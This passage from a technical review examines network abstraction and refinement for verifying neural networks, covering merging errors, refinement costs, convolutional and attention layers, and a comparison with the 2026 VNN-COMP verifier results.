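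Choosing a tool's settings on one set of queries and testing it on another would also help. Elboher and colleagues chose full merging after experiments on ACAS Xu and then measured CEGAR-NN on the same family of networks, but full merging was the worse setting on Liu and colleagues' queries.

A tool could combine abstraction with direct verification by trying abstraction for one minute and then, if that found no answer, giving the original network to Marabou. On the 900 robustness queries from 2020, this would add at most 15 hours in total to Marabou's time and keep the answers that abstraction finds within a minute. On the 95 queries where CEGAR-NN failed, abstraction would take at most 95 minutes in total instead of up to 1,900 hours.

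## Why does the approach struggle on larger networks?

All the networks in these experiments had fewer than 1,000 hidden neurons. The abstract version of a larger network still has to be small enough for the verifier. If the verifier can handle about 300 hidden neurons in the time available, abstraction has to remove 90% of the hidden neurons from a network with 3,000 and 99% from one with 30,000. But preparing the network for merging first makes it larger, the errors from merging grow with depth, and correcting them takes more calls to the verifier.

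### The network grows before it shrinks

The four-copy scheme of Elboher and colleagues can turn 3,000 hidden neurons into 12,000. Merging then has to remove 75% of the 12,000 just to get back to the original size, and 97.5% to get down to 300 neurons.

Most neurons in a fully connected network need all four copies. Once the next layer has inc and dec copies of its neurons, a neuron needs all four if it has at least one positive and one negative outgoing weight. The four copies have different labels, so the tool can't merge them. It can shrink the network back to its original size only by merging copies of different neurons, which usually introduces error.

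NARv splits each neuron into at most two copies instead of four, so a network of 3,000 neurons grows to at most 6,000. Merging then has to remove 50% of those to return to the original size and 95% to reach 300. Methods that replace weights or biases with intervals need no copies, but their intervals widen from layer to layer.

### Errors grow with depth

Merging replaces each incoming weight with the worst one in the group, and later layers multiply the resulting error. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. In each hidden layer, the first neuron has a weight of 1 on everything it receives, and the second has a weight of 2. The output is the sum of the last two neurons.

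At x = 1, the layers have the values (1, 2), (3, 6) and (9, 18), so the output is 27. All the neurons are pos and inc, so we can merge the two neurons in each layer. The table shows the sum of each layer's values at x = 1, counting a merged neuron twice because its outgoing weight is the sum of two weights.

| Layers merged | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 27 |
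| 1 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 16 | 48 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Merging the first layer raises its sum by only 1. Each later layer triples what it receives, so the error is 3 in the second layer and 9 in the output. Merging the later layers increases the error further, because a merged layer multiplies its input by 4 instead of 3. With L merged layers, the output is too high by a factor of (4/3)^L, which is about 2.4 for three layers, 5.6 for six and 75 for fifteen.

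The error can be worse when the output is a difference, as it is when a robustness query compares two scores. Suppose we add a second copy of the whole network and subtract its output from the first copy's. The true result is always 0. At x = 1, merging raises the first copy's output from 27 to 64. The neurons in the second copy are dec, so merging takes their smallest weights and lowers that copy's output from 27 to 8. The merged network therefore outputs 64 − 8 = 56.

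The Freeze operation of Liu and colleagues limits this growth. It takes its constants from bounds on the original network, so a frozen neuron doesn't inherit errors from merges in earlier layers. If we freeze the last hidden layer in the difference example, the inc neurons take their upper bounds of 9 and 18, and the dec neurons take their lower bounds of 0. The output is then 27, which is better than 56 but still far from 0, because the bounds don't capture the fact that the two halves rise and fall together. Bounds also tend to loosen with depth, so freezing tends to lose precision in deeper networks too.

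### What repeated refinement costs

Cohen and colleagues describe an intrinsic trade-off between performance and accuracy, because more accurate abstract networks are almost always larger. The refinement loop searches for a network that is both small and accurate enough, and must run the verifier at each size it tries.

The total time depends on where the refinement loop stops. Suppose the original network has 300 neurons, verification time doubles with every 10 neurons, and each refinement adds 20 neurons. Verifying a network of n neurons then takes 2^(n/10) units of time. Each round takes four times as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take about 4/3 as long as the last one.

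| Neurons when the loop stops | Total time compared with verifying the original |
|---|---|
| 240 | 48 times faster |
| 280 | 3 times faster |
| 300 | One third slower |
| 340 | 21 times slower |

If the loop stops at 240 neurons, for example, its last round is 2^6 = 64 times faster than direct verification, but the whole loop is only 48 times faster because the earlier rounds also take time. The loop can go beyond 300 neurons because the preparation step enlarged the network. In this model, the loop saves time only if it stops below about 296 neurons.

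The size of each refinement step also matters. If the loop added one neuron at a time, its total running time would be about 15 times that of the last round. It would be only 4.3 times faster than direct verification if it stopped at 240 neurons, and 15 times slower if it reached 300. Large steps avoid most of this repetition but can overshoot. If the proof first succeeds at 241 neurons, a loop that adds 20 at a time stops at 260 and is 12 times faster than direct verification, while one that adds 60 at a time reaches 300 and saves no time.

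NARv, CLEVEREST and residual reasoning try to reduce this computation in the ways described earlier. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying compressed networks, searches the cases it has ruled out for minimal unsat cores, which are small sets of constraints that contradict one another. It then skips any later case that contains one. Elboher and colleagues also planned to let several computers explore different combinations of merges and refinements at once, which would shorten the wait but could increase the total computation.

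Under this model, even a large speed-up may not be enough. Reducing a 3,000-neuron network to 2,400 neurons makes verification about 10^18 times faster, but it would still take 2^210 times as long as verifying a network of 300 neurons.

### What the cost model leaves out

The model counts all neurons, although the unstable ones cause most of the difficulty. Suppose that 60 of the 300 neurons are unstable. If abstraction removes 60 stable neurons, the model predicts that verification will be 64 times faster, but the verifier still has up to 2^60 combinations to consider. If abstraction removes the 60 unstable neurons instead, and the rest stay stable, the verifier can settle the abstract query with a single linear program.

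The model also assumes that every query of a given size takes the same time. But the verifier may find a counterexample in a very coarse network almost immediately, so the early rounds may take much less time than the model predicts.

The model also leaves out the time spent building each abstract network, and the looser bounds and extra unstable neurons that merging can cause, which makes it too optimistic. It is useful for comparing stopping points, but not for predicting speed-ups on real networks.

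### Does abstraction work better on wide networks?

A wide layer may contain many neurons that do nearly the same thing, and abstraction could then remove a larger share of them. Chau and colleagues' results suggest this: they removed 80% of the neurons from wide MNIST networks with little loss of accuracy. But accuracy on sample images is a much weaker requirement than a sound proof. Ladner and Althoff note that clustering neurons by their behaviour on a data set leaves 80–90% of them in the network when formal error bounds are required.

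Ladner and Althoff's sound method kept 5–15% of the neurons in MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, but 61% for one property of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 50 per layer. This fits the idea that wide networks shrink more, but the two tests also used different tasks, properties and input regions, so width may not be the reason. Settling this would take an experiment that varies only the width.

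Greater width may also do little to help the max/min merge, which works well when two neurons have similar incoming weights. Neurons in a wide network have many incoming weights, which makes a close match harder to guarantee. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1, and we divide that range into four equal parts. With five incoming weights there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible combinations of parts, so among any 1,025 neurons, two must share a combination, and their corresponding weights differ by at most 0.5. With 50 incoming weights there are about 10^30 combinations, so no realistic number of neurons guarantees a similar pair, although training may still produce one.

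Methods based on the range of each neuron's value avoid this difficulty because they can remove any neuron whose value barely changes over the allowed inputs, whatever its weights. A wide network may have more such neurons, but the errors from removing them add up. Suppose each removed neuron varies by 0.01, and typical weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the width, as they are under common initialisation schemes. Removing 100 neurons with outgoing weights of 0.1 can change a sum in the next layer by 0.1, while removing 10,000 neurons with weights of 0.01 can change it by 1.

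*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose values rise and fall together on a set of inputs, even if those values differ in size. It replaces one neuron with a multiple of the other plus a constant. This can find more redundancy than comparing weights, but as with other merging based on samples, a proof that uses the smaller network would need a separate error bound.

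### Convolutional layers

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights and a bias. On a 28 × 28 image it produces 26 × 26 = 676 values, so the equivalent fully connected layer has 676 neurons and 529,984 weights, all but 6,084 of them zero. Max-pooling layers often follow, and each of their neurons outputs the largest value in a small patch.

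The max/min merge works poorly on convolutional layers because neighbouring neurons apply the same weights to different pixels. For example, a kernel that subtracts each pixel from the one before it gives the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₃). If both are inc, merging them takes the larger weight on each pixel and gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The merged neuron measures brightness instead of detecting edges, so on a uniform grey patch where every pixel is 0.5, it outputs 1 while both original neurons output 0.

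*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) removes connections instead of merging neurons. Its tool, CNN-Abs, uses bound propagation to find the range of each neuron in a chosen layer. It then cuts the neuron's incoming connections and treats it as a new input that can take any value in that range. CNN-Abs can then delete earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. The new inputs can take every combination of values that the original neurons could, so UNSAT for the smaller network implies UNSAT for the original.

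The smaller network loses the relationships between the neurons we cut and the others. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference. The original output is always 0. If we cut one neuron and keep only its range, it can be 1 while the other is −1, so the output can reach 2. That bound is enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but not that it stays below 1.

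CNN-Abs starts by cutting every neuron in the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. This also removes all the earlier layers. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, the tool restores some of the neurons, along with the earlier neurons they depend on. A max-pooling neuron that covers a 2 × 2 patch of the 3 × 3 convolution above depends on only four convolutional neurons and 16 pixels. In a fully connected network, restoring one neuron would usually bring back all the earlier layers, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect little benefit for such networks.

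CNN-Abs was tested on three MNIST networks with 2,719, 4,564 and 4,636 neurons. The test used 900 queries, with a one-hour limit, to check whether a small change to an image could make the network choose the label it had ranked second. CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than plain Marabou, and on the queries that both solved, it took 15.7% less time on average. CNN-Abs also includes a new way to bound max-pooling neurons, so if plain Marabou ran without it, some of the gain may come from better bounds rather than from abstraction.

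The gain was almost entirely on UNSAT queries. CNN-Abs proved 61 that Marabou could not finish in time, and most UNSAT queries ended on small networks after few refinements. On SAT queries the two tools took similar times, and CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network. One reason may be that the first abstract network has no connection to the image, so the verifier can choose values for the cut neurons that cause a violation without finding pixels that would produce those values. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest repairing such counterexamples as future work. They also conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective, as the cost model predicts for small steps.

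The largest network in any of these refinement experiments has 4,636 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues used has 3,682 neurons, of which 3,072 are inputs.

Ladner and Althoff's method also covers convolutional networks. It uses the fact that neurons for neighbouring pixels often have similar values, even though their weights apply to different pixels. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) converts convolutional and pooling layers exactly into fully connected ones, then reduces the number of neurons with a bounded error. It represents the possible values with hybrid zonotopes, which are sets described by continuous variables and variables that must be −1 or 1. The two-valued variables can represent a ReLU's on and off cases exactly. The computed output set always contains the true one, and can equal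 it if the method skips the reduction.

### Other activation functions

The max/min merge needs an activation function that never decreases as its input rises, and the values entering a merged neuron must be non-negative. The sigmoid meets both conditions because it is increasing and its output lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues say their approach could handle any monotonic activation, including sigmoid and tanh, but they tested only ReLU.

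Tanh would need an extra step because its output can be negative. Suppose a neuron with value tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76 feeds two inc neurons with weights 1 and 2. Their outputs are tanh(−0.76) ≈ −0.64 and tanh(−1.52) ≈ −0.91. Merging them keeps the larger weight, 2, and gives −0.91, which is below the first neuron's output of −0.64. The merged network could produce a false proof, just as it could with negative inputs. Before merging, we can apply the same repair by adding 1 to every tanh output, which makes it non-negative, and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate.

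The approach is harder to apply to activation functions that can both rise and fall. GELU, which is common in language models, falls from about −0.05 to −0.16 as its input rises from −2 to −1, and then rises again. Increasing one neuron's value can therefore raise the next neuron's value in some cases and lower it in others, so the inc and dec labels no longer work.

Ladner and Althoff's method needs no labels, so it works with any activation function applied to each neuron separately. The sigmoid network in their tolerance experiment had 1,200 neurons. For a given image, many of them had values close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the method could replace many neurons with narrow intervals. Elboher and colleagues report that Pulina and Tacchella's earlier sigmoid abstraction handled only a few dozen neurons.

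A refinement loop is also no longer guaranteed to reach a verdict when the network uses sigmoids, because a sigmoid, unlike a ReLU, doesn't become linear after one split. It stays curved however many times the verifier splits its range.

### Many outputs

The max/min merge works only on networks with one output, so a robustness query needs an extra neuron for each wrong class. Elboher and colleagues consider the added neurons negligible compared with the size of a typical network, but a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 999 of them.

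The combined output also makes the query sensitive to errors in every comparison, because the merged network must keep the scores of all the wrong classes below that of the correct one. If merging overestimates even one of them by more than its margin, the verifier can return a spurious counterexample.

A tool can instead check one wrong class at a time, with a separate abstraction for each. This makes each query easier but requires nine queries for ten classes and 999 for 1,000. Methods with interval weights or biases keep all the outputs, so they don't need to combine them. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers in the experiments of Liu, Cohen, Ostrovsky and their colleagues all had ten outputs, so those experiments didn't test the effect of having many more classes.

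### Residual connections and attention

None of those experiments included residual connections or attention, though other researchers may have tried them. Liu and colleagues describe recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier values back in as inputs, as an open problem for their method.

Residual connections, which carry values past one or more layers and add them to the result, make it difficult to keep the abstraction accurate. Marabou already accepts such connections, as Elboher and colleagues note in their paper on proof production. The merging proof should also extend to them if the tool counts every connection and the values are non-negative.

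Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(u₁ + f₁) and ReLU(u₂ + f₂), where u₁ and u₂ arrive through the residual connection and f₁ and f₂ come from the layers it bypasses. The first neuron has a weight of 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, and the second has the reverse. If both neurons are inc, the merged neuron has a weight of 1 on each input, so it adds u₁ and u₂. When u₁ and u₂ are both 1 and the other terms are 0, each original neuron outputs 1, but the merged neuron outputs 2. Merging 64 such neurons would give an output of 64.

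Attention is a bigger obstacle. This part of a transformer combines information from different positions in the input, using weights it computes from the input itself, so the max/min merge has no fixed weights to compare there. The direction of an effect can also change from one input to another. For example, suppose an attention layer computes p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂, where p is a weight between 0 and 1. Raising p increases the result if v₁ is 3 and v₂ is 1, but decreases it if the two values are swapped. The neurons that determine p are therefore neither inc nor dec.

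Interval methods don't need a fixed direction, but Ladner and Althoff's soundness proof covers only activations that act on each neuron separately. It therefore doesn't cover softmax, which computes each attention weight from several values at once. Their method could still shrink the ordinary layers between attention layers if a tool could compute sound bounds on the values entering those layers, but the bounds would have to be tight for the method to remove many neurons.

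## How does it compare with the verifiers that lead today?

The verifiers that handle the largest networks keep them at full size. They use graphics processors to propagate bounds, which lets them work on many cases of a branch-and-bound search at once. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, held in Lisbon in July. Thirteen tools took part, and none of their developers mentions merging neurons or proving a property on a smaller network.

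### How the competition works

Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related queries form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Teams also choose their tool's settings, and some adapt them to each benchmark.

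A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportional scores. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the tool finishes in time. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. If it had timed out on those 86 queries, it would have scored about 89 there and finished third overall instead of fourth.

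The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They usually have no such check for an UNSAT answer, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This makes some high scores hard to interpret. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries about small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 200 answers need independent confirmation. Another tool, SobolBox, scored 100 on two benchmarks, although its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound.

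Rounding errors can also lead to points for contradictory answers to the same query. On one benchmark of 50 queries, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and two other tools with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one query earned points for both answers. The 2026 rules allow this when the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

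Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. It had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice. α,β-CROWN won both times, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points when counterexamples had to hold exactly and the full 1,600 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10^−6.

In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six with 245. These are the six best tools on the regular track, with their 2025 scores under the exact rule:

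| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Queries solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular queries and had the top score on every extended benchmark. Its developers proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which could have given it an advantage. But it also had the highest score, sometimes shared, on all 17 of the others.

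Vibecheck came a close second with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which the developers describe as "maybe new".

### What makes the leading tools scale

α,β-CROWN starts with the straight-line bounds described earlier and tightens them in several ways.

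The α in its name stands for slopes that the tool can adjust. Let x be the sum entering an unstable neuron, with x between −1 and 1. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least αx. Suppose we need a lower bound on ReLU(x) − x/2. The bound is −x/2 with α = 0 and x/2 with α = 1, and both can be as low as −½. With α = ½, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, so the tool improves the slopes in steps, following the gradient of the bound.

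The β brings the conditions from earlier splits into the bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the current case requires x ≥ 0. A bound that ignores this condition gives only x ≥ −1. But under this condition, βx can't be negative for any β ≥ 0, so x ≥ x − βx. Setting β = 1 makes the right side 0, which raises the lower bound to 0. The tool can do this during bound propagation, without calling a separate linear programming solver.

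Cutting planes are extra inequalities that rule out values the relaxation allows but the network can't produce. For example, the earlier neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) can't both be positive. If aᵢ is 1 when hᵢ is on and 0 when it is off, this constraint is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. α,β-CROWN infers some of its cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search. Residual reasoning records similar information in clauses such as "v₁ is off or v₂ is off", but uses them to skip cases instead of tightening bounds.

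The other leading tools combine similar parts in different ways:

- **PyRAT** uses zonotopes, shapes that record how different neurons' values depend on the same inputs. It splits input ranges on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.
- **CORA** also uses zonotopes. It processes them in batches on a graphics processor and repeatedly narrows down the set of inputs that could violate the property.
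- **NeuralSAT** borrows clause learning from solvers for true/false formulas. When a combination of on/off states leads to a contradiction, it records a clause that rules out the same contradiction later.
- **NNV** tries sampling first, then increasingly precise set-based analyses. It can also use a statistical method for larger networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much a tool can prove without splitting a query into cases. It runs an attack and then bound propagation with adjustable slopes. It proved 544 regular queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Most of the difference probably comes from branching and tighter bounds, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and had no results on some benchmarks.

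### Do any entrants use network abstraction?

CORA is the verifier most likely to use network reduction, because its team includes Ladner and Althoff, who developed the reduction method with interval biases. But the team's descriptions for 2025 and 2026 mention only zonotopes, splitting and input refinement, and the 2026 competition report doesn't cite their paper on network reduction. CORA's result therefore isn't evidence for or against that method.

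Marabou, the verifier used in most of the abstraction experiments, wasn't ranked in either year, so the rankings can't show how it compares with the current leaders or whether abstraction would close any gap. Its developers did contribute a benchmark, in which an image generator distorts handwritten digits before a classifier labels them.

One benchmark does roughly the opposite of abstraction. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. A simple way to do this uses the identity

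z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

If z lies between 1 and 3, a neuron that outputs z is always on, but both neurons on the right are unstable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which includes original and rewritten networks. NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. Queries on the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit. An exact reduction that recognised the added neurons might help the weaker tools here, but it could not increase the number of queries the two leaders solved.

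### The largest networks and what the proofs cover

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per query. Every query concerned changes to the pixels of a single image. Some allowed only one pixel to change and others all 150,528 values. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes, and very small changes may leave few neurons unstable, even in a network this large.

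Properties that cover a wider set of inputs mostly concern networks with few inputs or few parameters:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What each query covers | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Pixel changes to one image | 18 proofs in 18 queries |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole input square | 20 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 32 |
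| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to one image | 139 proofs and 38 counterexamples in 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 to one image | 123 proofs in 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range of flight situations | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 |
| Control-system certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within set limits | 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 12 |

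The last row comes closest to what engineers usually mean by safety. Each network there includes a model of a control system, and the verifier must check whether a safety certificate holds in every allowed state. The VGG-16 proofs are much narrower, showing only that certain changes to 18 images don't alter the classifier's answer. They don't cover other images or show that the classifier is safe to use in a car.

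The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the lattice networks have tens of millions of parameters, but most of these are zero, and each network has only two inputs. Five tools, including SobolBox, whose method is unsound, scored 100 on the lattice networks. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest lattice networks, but α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of their 200 queries.

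### Why the sizes are not directly comparable

The competition reports sizes in parameters, while papers on abstraction usually count neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons has 512 hidden neurons and about 269,000 parameters. Convolutional networks reuse their weights, so they can have many neurons but few parameters.

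Counting neurons still leaves a large gap. The standard VGG-16 design has about 13.6 million ReLUs, roughly 3,000 times as many neurons as the largest network in the refinement experiments, which had 4,636. This doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN can handle any query on a network 3,000 times larger, because the tests differed in several other ways:

- **Hardware:** The leading competition tools used graphics processors. Marabou and Planet, the verifiers in most abstraction experiments, ran on ordinary processors.
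- **Time:** The abstraction experiments typically allowed between one hour and three days per query. The competition's limits ranged from seconds to an hour.
- **Choice of queries:** For its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed queries that basic bound propagation could already prove. Elboher and colleagues, by contrast, chose ACAS Xu inputs where the best advisory was far ahead, which tends to make a robustness query easier.
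- **Date:** Most of the abstraction results are from 2020 to 2022, and verifiers have improved since then.

### Has fast bound propagation made smaller networks unnecessary?

The case for abstraction on ACAS Xu has become much weaker. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property on 41 of the 45 networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 queries, including that property on all 45 networks, within 116 seconds per query. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding start-up time, on each of the first 45 queries in the published list, all of which are UNSAT.

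The older abstraction tools were far slower. In 2020, CEGAR-NN solved 58 of 90 safety queries on these networks with a limit of 20 hours per query. The competition's limit for the whole ACAS Xu benchmark is six hours. Even if the 2020 queries were harder on average, hardware alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A current abstraction tool would have to save time on queries that take only seconds, and building the smaller network could easily take longer than that.

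The same is true of other networks that suit the max/min merge. Six of the 24 regular benchmarks consist entirely of fully connected ReLU networks, the type Elboher and colleagues designed the merge for. α,β-CROWN solved 1,630 of the 1,658 queries in these six. The other 28 all came from one benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons and an average limit of 30 seconds per query. These queries would be a good test for abstraction, but a longer time limit might also be enough to solve them.

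α,β-CROWN left 209 queries across the whole regular track without an accepted answer. Besides those 28, 77 concern vision transformers and 85 come from three benchmarks of convolutional image classifiers. Most of the queries that remain hard therefore involve networks for which the max/min merge works poorly or has no direct equivalent.

### Could abstraction still help these verifiers?

Even so, network size can still matter for the best tools. One of the new benchmarks in 2026 uses image classifiers from certified training, which trains networks so that verifiers can prove their robustness more easily. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Three of the networks were wider versions of the other three:

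| Images and ε | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these timeouts took about 830 hours of computing time. The wider network had about twice as many timeouts as the narrower one in the first row but almost the same number in the second, so greater width doesn't always make verification harder. If the extra neurons in the wider networks are largely redundant, a sound reduction could help. It would need to work well on convolutional layers, as Ladner and Althoff's method may, and remove unstable neurons without loosening the bounds too much.

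A refinement loop could in principle use α,β-CROWN, but none of the experiments with CEGAR-NN, NARv, CEGARETTE and CNN-Abs used it, so they don't show how much time this would save. Zhong, Wang and Khoo's exact reduction helped existing verifiers, but it doesn't remove unstable neurons.

There are reasons to expect abstraction to speed up α,β-CROWN less than it speeds up Marabou. α,β-CROWN's linear bounds use relationships between neurons that merging can destroy. It also runs on a graphics processor, which handles the neurons of a layer in parallel, so halving their number may not halve the time per case. Even if it did, three refinement rounds would take longer in total than direct verification if each round examined as many cases.

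Abstraction might still be useful as one of several tools run side by side, even if it helps on only some queries. In the 2026 results, different verifiers sometimes solved different queries. On a variant of ACAS Xu with 50 queries, PyRAT found 40 proofs and no counterexamples, and Vibecheck found 34 proofs and four counterexamples, so together they solved at least 44 queries. But α,β-CROWN solved all 50, so adding either tool to it would not have helped there. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, found 38, so Vibecheck solved at least one query that α,β-CROWN did not.

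A direct test could start with the 2,994 queries that timed out on the certified-training networks. α,β-CROWN would run for another 1,000 seconds on the original network, and abstraction, with α,β-CROWN as its verifier, would run separately for the same time. If abstraction solved queries that the extra time did not, it would be worth adding even if it were slower on average.

Abstraction could also help make UNSAT answers checkable. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of these answers as a long-term goal for the competition and cite Elboher and colleagues' work on abstraction-based proof production. α,β-CROWN could serve as the fast verifier in that design and find a small network on which the property holds. A proof-producing verifier such as Marabou would then handle only the final query.
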